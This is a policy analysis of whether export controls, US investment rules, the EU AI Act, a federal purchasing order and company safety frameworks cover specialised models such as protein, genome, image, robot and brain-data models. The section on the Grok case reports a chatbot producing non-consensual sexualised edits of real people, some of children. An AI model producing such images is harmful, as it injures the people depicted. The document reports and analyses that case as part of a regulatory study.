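The draft also adds biotechnology as a prohibited sector. WilmerHale's list of restricted activities includes using biological systems to make medicines, biofuels, certain new materials, and controlled or novel harmful agents. Rhodium Group also lists sequencing technology and bioinformatics tools, and notes that most entries have no technical limits. It had expected the Treasury to start by requiring notification, to learn about the sector before prohibiting anything.

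The Treasury's reasons for adding biotechnology include the spread of biological weapons and the security of US supply chains, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The alert calls the draft's changes to the scope of covered technology "modest", which is hard to accept for biological models. A Chinese protein model the size of ESM3-open (2.7 × 10²¹ operations) falls below the current rule's compute thresholds, but the draft would prohibit any American investment in its developer.

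Under a flat ban, nobody would have to estimate compute, measure the share of biological data or decide whether a protein model is an AI product or a biotechnology product, because both are prohibited. But the rule would treat a large model of viral genomes the same as a small model of crop yields. The Treasury would also lose a source of information, because investors in Chinese AI could no longer notify it and proceed. It received about 100 notifications, covering AI and semiconductors, in the programme's first 21 months.

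The next table compares the revoked reporting order with the two versions of the investment rule. The investment columns assume that a Chinese company built the model and that its intended use does not change the result, except for the robot-control model.

| Model | Reporting order (revoked) | Investment rule in force | Proposed investment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | no report | no restriction | prohibited |
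| xTrimo | report | notify | prohibited |
| ESM3, largest | report | prohibited, by a margin of 7% | prohibited |
| Evo 2, largest | report | prohibited | prohibited |
| Mixed text and protein model, 9 × 10²⁴ | no report | notify | prohibited |
| Weather model | report only above 10²⁶ | notify above 10²³, prohibited above 10²⁵ | prohibited |
| Robot-control model | report only above 10²⁶ | notify, prohibited above 10²⁵ | prohibited |
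| GPT-6.2 Astra | probably report | almost certainly prohibited | prohibited |

### Export controls on model weights

The investment rule restricts money going to Chinese developers, while export controls restrict what American developers and manufacturers may send abroad. From January 2025 the export controls also covered model weights, but the government never enforced that control, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule that imposed it.

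In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* identifies the new control as entry 4E091 on the US control list.

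The entry had no lower threshold for biological models, although the executive order that set one was still in force when BIS wrote the entry. Evo 2 would have been exempt both because its weights are open and because it used about 1/46 of the threshold compute. The largest ESM3 model has closed weights but used about 1/93 of the threshold compute. The entry would not have required a company to get a licence to send either model's weights abroad.

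Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler told officials not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS promised a replacement. In the meantime, BIS issued three guidance documents. One, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Advanced Computing*, explained when existing "catch-all" controls apply to chips and other goods used to train AI. An exporter may need a licence if it knows that the resulting model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

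The catch-all control applies to protein models as well as chatbots, whatever their label or level of compute. But it depends on what the exporter knows about the end use, so it gives little protection against a customer with a plausible research purpose. It also does not require anyone to test the model.

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also left open a gap in the rules on cloud computing. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule had addressed this through entry 4E091, under which certain cloud services for Chinese developers were presumed to lead to an illegal export of the finished model's weights.

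### What replaced the weights control

The replacement came in November 2026, and its new controls cover chips and data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, which should also remove the entry for model weights. It also closes much of the cloud gap. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

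The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. US-based companies are exempt from this requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

The data-centre control depends on computing power and the customer's nationality. BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. Otherwise the type of model does not matter, so a Chinese company training a model abroad faces the same control whether it is a genome model or a chatbot.

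In practice the rule is likely to affect chatbot developers more than developers of scientific models. Under the European Commission's assumptions, training a model on the scale of Evo 2 takes about 4 million A100 chip-hours, while 10²⁶ operations take about 185 million. A customer renting 185 million chip-hours would almost certainly be using a "significant volume" of computing power, but one renting 4 million might not be.

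The export rules for a finished American biological model are much the same in late 2026 as they were before the Diffusion Rule. No compute threshold restricts the export of its weights, but an exporter who knows of a weapons use may still need a licence. This requirement rarely matters for open-weight models, because US export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that a developer has published for anyone to use.

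### Controls on biological equipment and software

Export controls on biology itself are older and more specific, and they deal mostly with physical equipment. The Treasury's draft investment rule refers to three entries on the US control list, as WilmerHale notes:

- **2B352** covers equipment for handling biological materials, such as certain fermenters and machines that synthesise DNA.
- **2D352** covers software for those synthesis machines, if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data.
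- **2E001** covers the technical know-how for developing controlled equipment and software.

The software entry is the closest of these to a biological AI model. Evo 2 also produces digital designs for genetic elements, which resembles part of the entry's description. But the entry covers software designed for a controlled machine, and Evo 2 runs on ordinary computer chips with no synthesiser attached, so it is probably outside the entry even without the exemption for published software. A company that built a genome model into a DNA synthesiser's control software would find it harder to argue that the entry doesn't apply.

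These entries restrict a later step than rules on models do. Someone who has designed a sequence still needs equipment, or a company that owns it, to make the molecule. A control on the equipment applies whether the design came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a person, so it is less vulnerable to changes in AI than a definition based on training data. But it doesn't help determine which models a developer should test before release.

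### The EU dual-use list

The European Union's list of controlled exports, annexed to Regulation 2021/821, has a similar gap. It covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including some biotechnology, but according to Qureshi and colleagues it does not currently include the weights or software of biological AI models. As in the United States, a separate catch-all provision can require a licence for unlisted items intended for biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

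Adding biological models to the list would have one clear advantage over the AI Act, because a model would not need to be general-purpose to be covered. Its status would depend on its technical description, so the EU could write an entry specifically for large protein or genome models. Qureshi and colleagues favour the idea as a way to limit the spread of models across borders, which the AI Act does not address because it regulates the EU's own market. They acknowledge that an export control would not address misuse by people inside the EU.

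The EU list generally exempts software in the public domain, meaning software available without restrictions on passing it on. A new entry could restrict exports of closed models such as the largest ESM3, but freely downloadable models such as ESM3-open would probably remain exempt unless the EU also changed the public-domain exemption.

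## Checking image, video, speech, robot and brain-data models

Many models take instructions in words but produce pictures, sounds or movements. Whether a rule covers them often depends on whether its drafters defined its scope by what a model produces, how broad its abilities are or what harm they wanted to prevent. A stand-alone image generator can fall outside a rule that covers a chatbot, even if both produce the same picture.

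### A federal purchasing rule for LLMs

One US rule, Executive Order 14319, applies to language models by name. President Trump signed it on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register published it as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only LLMs that are truthful when users ask for facts or analysis and that are politically neutral, which mainly means that the developer has not deliberately built partisan judgements into the model's outputs. The order covers bias and does not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

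The order defines an LLM as a generative AI model "trained on vast, diverse datasets" that enable it to "generate natural-language responses to user prompts". The definition has no compute threshold. ESM3 and Evo 2 fall outside it because they produce protein and DNA sequences rather than natural language.

A multimodal chatbot that answers in words, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, is an LLM under this definition. A chatbot that also draws pictures would qualify too, because the definition requires language output but doesn't exclude other kinds. The neutrality principle refers to an LLM's "outputs", so it arguably covers the pictures as well.

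A stand-alone image generator doesn't qualify because it responds to a written prompt with a picture. The picture may contain a few legible words, such as those on a shop sign, but they hardly count as a natural-language response.

This result is odd given the order's reasons. The order opens with complaints about three unnamed AI models, and two of the complaints concern images. It says one model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, and another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people. The order would cover a chatbot that drew such pictures itself, but a separate image generator that the chatbot passed the request to would fall outside the definition, although the user might notice no difference.

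The order left the White House budget office to decide how to treat other models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), makes the principles binding for any LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses or modifies it. The agency must include the principles in new contracts and ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way for users to report violations. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, may have to pay for removing the model.

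The memo is much less strict about tools for "image, voice, or multimodal generation". Agencies must use the guidance when deciding which documents to request, but only "where practicable". The memo gives these tools as examples of "other types of generative AI", so this weaker rule nominally covers a protein generator such as ESM3, for which political neutrality has no obvious meaning.

The word "multimodal" creates an overlap, because a chatbot that writes and draws fits both the definition of an LLM and this list. The definition should prevail, since the memo exists to carry out the order, but an agency that preferred the lighter rule would have some support in the text. An acquisition letter from the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce the principles when they buy LLMs, but it doesn't address the overlap.

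The memo does not bind agencies that use LLMs under a free, open-source licence, although they should still check such models first. It also excludes national security systems. It will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Applying the EU's list of outputs

The EU criterion for a GPAI model combines a compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP with a requirement that the model can generate language, images from text, or video from text. If developers train several models with 10²⁴ FLOP each, all of them pass the compute threshold, so only their outputs determine which ones meet the criterion.

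A **text-to-video generator** is normally a GPAI model under the European Commission's guidelines. It would not be one only if it were exceptionally narrow, for example if it could only animate photographs of furniture for a shop.

An **image upscaler** that can only increase the resolution of pictures is not a GPAI model, so its developer has none of the duties of a GPAI provider. It has the same compute as the video generator and also produces visual output, but its range of tasks is too narrow. The Commission has not said how many tasks are enough.

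**Music and speech** models show the same pattern. A voice assistant that can discuss any subject is covered, but a model that can only write songs or read text aloud is not. An instrumental music generator already fails the criterion because it produces no language. In its example of a sound-effects model, the Commission adds that the model's speech is inconsistent over a brief conversation, apparently as a sign that it could not do a chatbot's work.

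The guidelines give no example of a **robot-control model**. The criterion concerns what a model generates, not the instructions the robot receives, so a model that produces only movements does not meet it.

However, some developers make robot models by further training a model that can already describe pictures and answer questions. If the finished model can still answer in words, it meets the criterion. Two robot models with the same compute and nearly the same network could therefore be classified differently because only one developer removed the language output, even though removing it would not make the robot safer.

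A robot model without language output might still qualify under the Commission's exception for unusually general models. One that can cook, fold laundry and assemble furniture fits the phrase "a wide range of distinct tasks" better than a chess program does. But all these tasks involve moving objects, so the dispute over whether tasks within biology are varied enough would arise here too.

| Model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP | Meets the criterion? | Result under the guidelines |
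|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video generator | yes | GPAI model, unless exceptionally narrow |
| Image upscaler | yes, as the Commission reads it | outside if it only upscales |
| Song generator | yes, because lyrics count as speech | outside if it only makes music |
| Conversational voice assistant | yes | GPAI model |
| Robot model, movements only | no | outside, unless exceptionally general |
| Robot model that also answers in words | yes | GPAI model, unless exceptionally narrow |

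### Duties that apply whatever the model is called

GPAI status has little effect on the most obvious danger of a video generator, fake footage, which other parts of the AI Act address more directly. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Companies that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

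These duties have no compute threshold. The Commission's July 2026 guidelines extend the deepfake disclosure rule to realistic scenes that "could exist", even if the person or event shown never existed. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output.

Robots come under product-safety law, which also applies regardless of the type of model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act in July, moved most of the AI requirements for machinery into the EU's separate machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. An AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, as is true of many robot controllers. Systems that only add convenience or improve efficiency do not count, unless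 their failure would be dangerous.

A manufacturer could therefore have no duties as a GPAI provider and still have to show that its robot is safe. The machinery rules are better suited to a robot that might injure someone, but they were not written to assess whether a widely reused model has dangerous capabilities.

### The Grok image-editing case

In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised edits of photographs of real people without their consent. Some of the images showed children. Grok was built into the social network X, so users could request an edit and publish it there. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the EU agreed to ban such systems after "global outrage" over the images.

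At the time, the Commission could not yet impose fines under the Act's rules for GPAI models, and those rules did not specifically prohibit this kind of image. The case did not result from Grok avoiding a label, since an earlier model, Grok 3, had already been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk.

In January 2026, two regulators opened investigations into X under laws on online platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, used the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission used the Digital Services Act (DSA). Both laws concern how a service handles illegal or harmful content, so neither regulator had to decide what kind of model Grok was.

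Criminal law applied to the users. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares the offences in several countries. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to intentionally create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison, and possession or viewing with up to three. Britain has since added offences that cover the tools themselves, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on them.

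Platform law worked relatively well against X because X is large and well known. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that platform law works badly elsewhere. The DSA's strongest duties apply to the biggest platforms, but most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often hosted offshore. EU rules also apply only after the harm is done, and they depend on victims to find and report the images.

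Shultz and colleagues searched 200 such websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members affected, 46 of them women. That count includes members whose names appeared only in search results or on pages advertising the tools. Eight members, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. The figures are still good evidence that the problem extends well beyond one chatbot.

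xAI had a safety framework, but it did not address this harm. The version from August 2025 dealt with catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and with loss of control over AI. The company's terms of use did prohibit pornographic depictions of real people. Terms of use bind the customer, however, and do not commit the developer to testing whether its model will produce the images anyway.

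### The EU ban on nudification systems

The new EU ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Its two parts are both defined by what a system produces. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material.

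Neither part mentions compute, generality or language models. A small app with one function can break the rule as easily as a frontier chatbot. Under the European Union's text, a provider may not put a system on the market in two situations:

- The system is intended to produce the prohibited material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

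A dedicated "nudifier" fails the first test whatever filters it has, unless it can reliably establish the depicted person's consent. A general chatbot with image editing falls under the second test, so its legality depends on its safeguards. The recitals give examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

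The results for the models in the table above depend little on their GPAI status. A text-to-video generator needs safeguards, and so does a voice model that could imitate a real person in sexual audio. An upscaler that only sharpens an existing picture is exempt from the first part because it does not increase the exposure of intimate parts. An image-repair model that fills in missing areas could increase that exposure, so its provider may need safeguards, even though the Commission considers both this model and the upscaler too narrow to be GPAI models. The first part does not list written text among its materials, so it probably does not cover a chatbot that only writes.

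Companies that use an AI system break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making the material. The Act calls such users deployers, and its definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law therefore remains the main remedy against a private individual.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta about their platforms' role in distributing such apps (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

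Open-weight models are the hardest case because the provider can no longer watch for misuse or improve the filters once people have downloaded the model, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Before legislators settled the text, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could go too far for open-source AI. It argued that developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. Shultz and colleagues instead wanted the ban extended to the misuse of open-weight models.

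The final text is a compromise. A provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system in question, and the recitals list open-source release as one factor to consider. Misuse that takes significant technical modification does not count against the provider. The text doesn't define "significant", so a developer can reasonably doubt whether switching off a separate filter would qualify. The Commission's draft guidelines may help. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that they are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

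A rule of this kind is practical because an inspector can usually recognise the prohibited output and can try to reproduce it. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a protein model, because nobody can tell for certain from a sequence alone what the molecule will do.

### What developers test in image and video generators

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's cards for its image and video generators have focused on prohibited content and have not reported the kind of dangerous-capability tests that the company runs on its language models.

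In the card for Sora, a video generator released in December 2024, OpenAI said it had no evidence of significant risk in cybersecurity, in autonomy, or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because those risks depend on abilities that a video tool doesn't have. It did see persuasion risks, such as impersonation and misinformation. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the one category that clearly suited a video generator, from the tracked categories of its safety framework. In September 2025, it reported how reliably Sora 2's safeguards blocked material such as nudity, gore and extremist content.

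GPT-4o's image generator, released in March 2025, was part of the language model itself. OpenAI described it in an addendum to GPT-4o's existing system card that covered only the additional risks. For example, the model could alter photographs in ways that harm the people in them, or draw schematics or instructions for making weapons.

For the second risk, the developer can reasonably rely on the language model's tests if they show that the model doesn't know how to do something dangerous, because its pictures are then unlikely to reveal it. If the model knows but has learned to refuse, the developer needs to check that it also refuses when the user asks for a diagram. The developer of a stand-alone generator such as Sora can sensibly argue from its limited scope, but needs to revisit that argument if it later connects the generator to a more capable language model.

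### Brain foundation models

Brain foundation models fit the existing labels even less well. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train these models on large collections of brain recordings, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The training method is masked prediction, as in ESM2, but with brain signals in place of amino acids.

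Once trained, a brain-data model needs little extra data for a new task. Developers used five examples to adapt BrainWave to detect early Alzheimer's disease, and fewer than ten to adapt it to distinguish children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from those without it. Other possible uses include simulating the course of a patient's illness and decoding intended movements or speech. A start-up is testing a model with the Cleveland Clinic to assist neurologists in intensive care, and the company Muse is putting models into headbands that track sleep. Hanley and colleagues caution that the models' reliability in real use is not yet known.

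They call these models "general-purpose AI systems", but a regulator might not agree. A model that outputs a diagnosis or a predicted brain signal produces none of the outputs on the EU's list. One that turns brain activity into written words generates text, but the Commission could exclude it as too narrow, just as it excludes a model that only transcribes speech. For the laws in California, New York and Illinois to cover a brain model, it would have to exceed 10²⁶ operations and be "designed for generality of output". Whether it meets the second condition is as doubtful as it is for a genome model. Executive Order 14319 would cover a brain model only if it gave natural-language responses to prompts.

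Rules based on use are more helpful, but they can treat similar models differently. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to medical devices, as Mayer Brown notes, so they would probably cover the model in intensive care from August 2028. They might not cover a similar model in a headband sold for general wellness, because coverage depends heavily on the provider's stated intended purpose.

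Hanley and colleagues describe the governance of these models as "fragmented and unclear", and they worry most about the training data. Developers combine new data from commercial devices with recordings that hospitals collected decades ago, under strict rules and for specific studies. The patients could not have foreseen this use of their recordings. Compute thresholds and lists of outputs don't address the problem, because neither depends on where the data came from.

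GPAI status in the EU would help somewhat, because the provider would have to publish a summary of its training content. The provider would also need a copyright policy, but copyright doesn't suit recordings of a patient's brain. Hanley and colleagues suggest moving from ownership and copyright to stewardship, dignity and collective governance for such data.

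## Finding out whether a developer's own safety policy applies

Even if no law covers a model, its developer may have promised to test it. Companies publish these promises in safety frameworks, which describe how they check for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they add. Whether a framework applies to a scientific model depends on the framework's scope clause and sometimes on a definition in its glossary.

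### From Bletchley to Seoul

The first international statement on frontier AI included some specialised models. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published. It describes the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", as long as they match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The signatories were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

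The phrase about narrow AI was an addition to the UK government's own definition for the summit, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes and which covered only general-purpose models. A protein-design model could fit the longer definition if "match or exceed" refers to particular abilities, since specialised tools were well ahead of chatbots at protein design in 2023. That reading is more sensible, because if "match or exceed" referred to overall ability, no narrow model could qualify and the addition would have no effect.

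In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. Each company promised to assess its frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems", almost exactly the UK's earlier wording. It also limits every reference to a model or system to frontier AI, so the commitments do not apply to a protein model.

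Governments included narrow AI when they described the risk in the Bletchley text, but companies left it out of their promises in the Seoul text. This narrower scope does not prove that anyone had decided specialised models were safe. The Bletchley text expressed concern and created no specific duties, whereas the Seoul text lists commitments by companies such as Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Samsung. No university or specialist biology company was among the original sixteen.

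### What the current frameworks cover

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the Seoul definition closely. Under its glossary, a "model" must be trained on a large data set, "display significant generality", be able to do a wide range of distinctive tasks and have high-impact capabilities. Its general abilities in reasoning and in acting as an agent must also come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. AlphaFold 3 does not meet this definition, because it predicts molecular structures and has no general reasoning ability.

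The framework's biological threshold would suit a specialised model better than its glossary does. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The wording does not require the help to be text, so a protein model could in principle reach the threshold, but the framework would not require anyone to check. Google DeepMind "may" run a preliminary check on models behind the frontier, which could include AlphaFold 3, to see whether they need a full assessment.

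OpenAI has two frameworks with different scopes. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that an existing report on safeguards does not address. The clause gives frontier models as one example and sets no requirement for generality, modality or compute.

A specialised protein model would be covered if it had such a chance. It is unlikely to reach the "High" threshold in biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices, because a novice could do little with a list of amino acids. The higher "Critical" threshold is more relevant, since a model can reach it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases. The policy's scope is broad, but the company has to judge what a model might be able to do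 before testing it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. It covers only frontier models as California defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. A specialised protein model would fall outside it unless it met one of those definitions. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but for a protein model outside the new framework, the older one would be a voluntary policy.

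Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the simplest scope. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers "all publicly deployed models". If Anthropic released a protein model to the public, the next report would have to include evidence about the model's capabilities and safeguards. The company can analyse similar models together, so a small one might get little space.

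A protein model shared only with selected laboratories might not count as "publicly deployed". The policy also covers some models that Anthropic uses internally, but only if they pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. The report would not have to cover an internal model because of biological risk alone.

| Framework | What it covers | A specialised protein model from the same company |
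|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | general-purpose frontier models | outside, with an optional preliminary check |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | deployments that might reach a capability threshold | covered if the company thinks it might reach one |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | models that meet California's definition or are in the EU's stricter tier | outside |
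| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | all publicly deployed models and some internal ones | covered if publicly deployed |

### How companies assessed their own science models

A developer may still assess a model that falls outside its framework. Google DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold 3 separately in May 2024, days before it published the first version of its framework. It consulted 50 specialists, according to an ASBMB Today opinion article, *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. Google DeepMind concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that it could release the model safely because AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available structure predictors.

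That conclusion is plausible for a model that predicts structures, but the comparison is easier to pass than the one in the framework's biological threshold, which measures a model's help against a world without generative AI. A developer that compares each new model only with existing tools can approve a series of small increases without assessing the total. The framework partly shares this problem, because the company may also consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

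The limits on access to AlphaFold 3 are weak evidence of a safety policy. Anyone can use a version of it through Google DeepMind's service, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the weights. The editor-in-chief of *Nature* appeared to suggest that biosecurity was a reason for publishing the model without open code, but according to ASBMB Today, the company never explicitly gave that reason. AlphaGenome, which predicts gene activity from human and mouse DNA, has similar conditions. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* forbid users to share the model with commercial organisations. Rules like this restrict access by employer without screening users for possible misuse.

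Google DeepMind has since addressed its science models more directly. In July 2026, it and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a joint approach to biological threats that partly aims to prevent misuse of their models (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google DeepMind is also giving trusted governments, researchers and biosecurity partners wider access to some models and agents. The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats* reports that the company classes these as "low-risk" restricted releases.

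For a low-risk release of a model within the framework, Google DeepMind can skip the full capability assessment if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, said it would not launch a model without appropriate safeguards if the model had reached a critical capability level, and that none had reached one.

Life-science systems built on chatbots are easier to bring under a developer's safety framework because the developer already tests the underlying model. Google's AI Co-Scientist, a group of agents that propose research hypotheses, runs on the company's general-purpose Gemini models. Epoch AI lists it among the few biology-specific systems whose developers have adopted risk-management practices like those for frontier LLMs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release,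 so it covers GPT-6.2 Astra, including the model's work on proteins.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to GPT-4b micro, the protein model that the company built with Retro Biosciences. The framework would cover the model only if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. OpenAI promises to publish assessment results for "major deployments", and providing a model to one research partner may not count as one. The company could therefore have assessed GPT-4b micro, or decided that it did not need to, without leaving a public record.

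### Which policy applied to Evo 2

The Arc Institute built Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA, and neither was among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including NVIDIA but not the Arc Institute.

NVIDIA's policy is therefore the only one on the list that might have applied. NVIDIA could have chosen to extend it to Evo 2, but the Seoul commitments would not have required even a signatory to do so, because Evo 2 is not a general-purpose model. The commitments also concern the models a company itself develops and deploys, and do not specify who is responsible for a joint project.

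Epoch AI reports that the Evo 2 team managed risks before release in a similar way to frontier LLM developers and left some pathogen-related sequences out of the training data. The Seoul commitments would not require the Arc Institute to do the same for a successor to Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale went further with ESM3 by publishing its own framework, which at least gives outsiders a promise they can hold the company to.

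### How common assessments and safeguards are

Evo 2 and ESM3 are exceptions. The best evidence comes from Epoch AI's 2026 database of 1,196 models, which the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned. The database covers models released since about September 2024, including frontier LLMs relevant to biology.

The researchers searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. They used language models to screen the abstracts and then the full texts, and to extract details such as each model's training data and safeguards. They reviewed by hand 72 "notable" models, chosen for reasons such as high citation counts or a prominent developer. AI annotated the other 1,124, and a person checked only the entries with a reported safeguard.

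Epoch AI counted three practices separately. A risk assessment is a formal process before release, such as consulting biosecurity experts. An evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous. A safeguard is a measure to reduce harm, such as filtering outputs or restricting access. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of models, a documented evaluation for 2.3%, and at least one of the two for 3%. It found documented safeguards for 3.2%.

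Frontier LLMs account for much of even these low figures. 95% of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Epoch AI's summary gives percentages, so the counts below are reconstructed from the few whole numbers that fit them all.

| Documented practice | All 1,196 models | Frontier LLMs (about 22) | Other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 30 | 18 | 12 |
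| Risk-related evaluation | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 38 | 21 | 17 |

The two groups also use different safeguards. Nearly all the frontier LLMs with safeguards filter requests or answers while the model is in use, and 62% restrict access. Of the 17 other models, only one filters during use. Eleven use safety techniques applied after the main training, and six use training data from which dangerous sequences have been removed. Filtering during use works only while the developer controls the server, and most developers in biology release their work openly. About 58% of their models have open code for running them, 46% have open training data and 23% have open weights. Only 3.8% are limited to access through an online programming interface (API).

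The database has several limits:

- **It relies on published papers.** Models that drug companies keep in-house are mostly missing. The researchers also left out about 165 papers that they would have had to buy individually.
- **AI did most of the annotation.** The manual check could remove safeguards that the software had wrongly reported, but it could not find ones that the software had missed. The true rate may therefore be somewhat higher than 3.2%.
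- **It does not measure whether safeguards work.** A model with a weak filter counts the same as one with a strong filter.

The first two limits could change the exact figures, but they are unlikely to close a gap as wide as 95% against 1.4%.

### Whether the low rate is a problem

A low rate could be appropriate. Universities produce most of the published models, which typically have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Almost half are for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, which are central to ordinary drug research. Carter and Butchello, whose access plan is described below, also note that many biological AI tools do not contribute significantly to biosecurity risk. Requiring safeguards on all of them would take up researchers' time and prevent little harm.

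This is a good argument against expecting 95% of biological models to have safeguards. It is less convincing as a defence of 1.4%, for two reasons. First, small size is weak evidence of safety. Epoch AI thinks compute may matter even less for misuse than for biological models' other abilities. Second, the database includes models that predict how readily a virus spreads or resists drugs, and 38 of the models used GISAID, a collection of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Much of that work is for public health, but it is closer to the risks that concern biosecurity experts than work on industrial enzymes.

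Second, the rate is low even among prominent models. About 25 of the 72 notable models (35%) had safeguards. If all the frontier LLMs are in that group, as seems likely, they account for 21 of the 25, which leaves about four with safeguards among the other 50 (8%). The large number of obscure academic models cannot explain this figure, although some of those 50 may also be harmless.

The scarcity of risk assessments is harder to defend than the scarcity of safeguards. A harmless model needs no safeguards, but someone has to consider the risks to know that it is harmless. For many models, a short check of the training data and intended use would be enough. Some developers may already do this without mentioning it in their papers, and they could report it by adding a paragraph.

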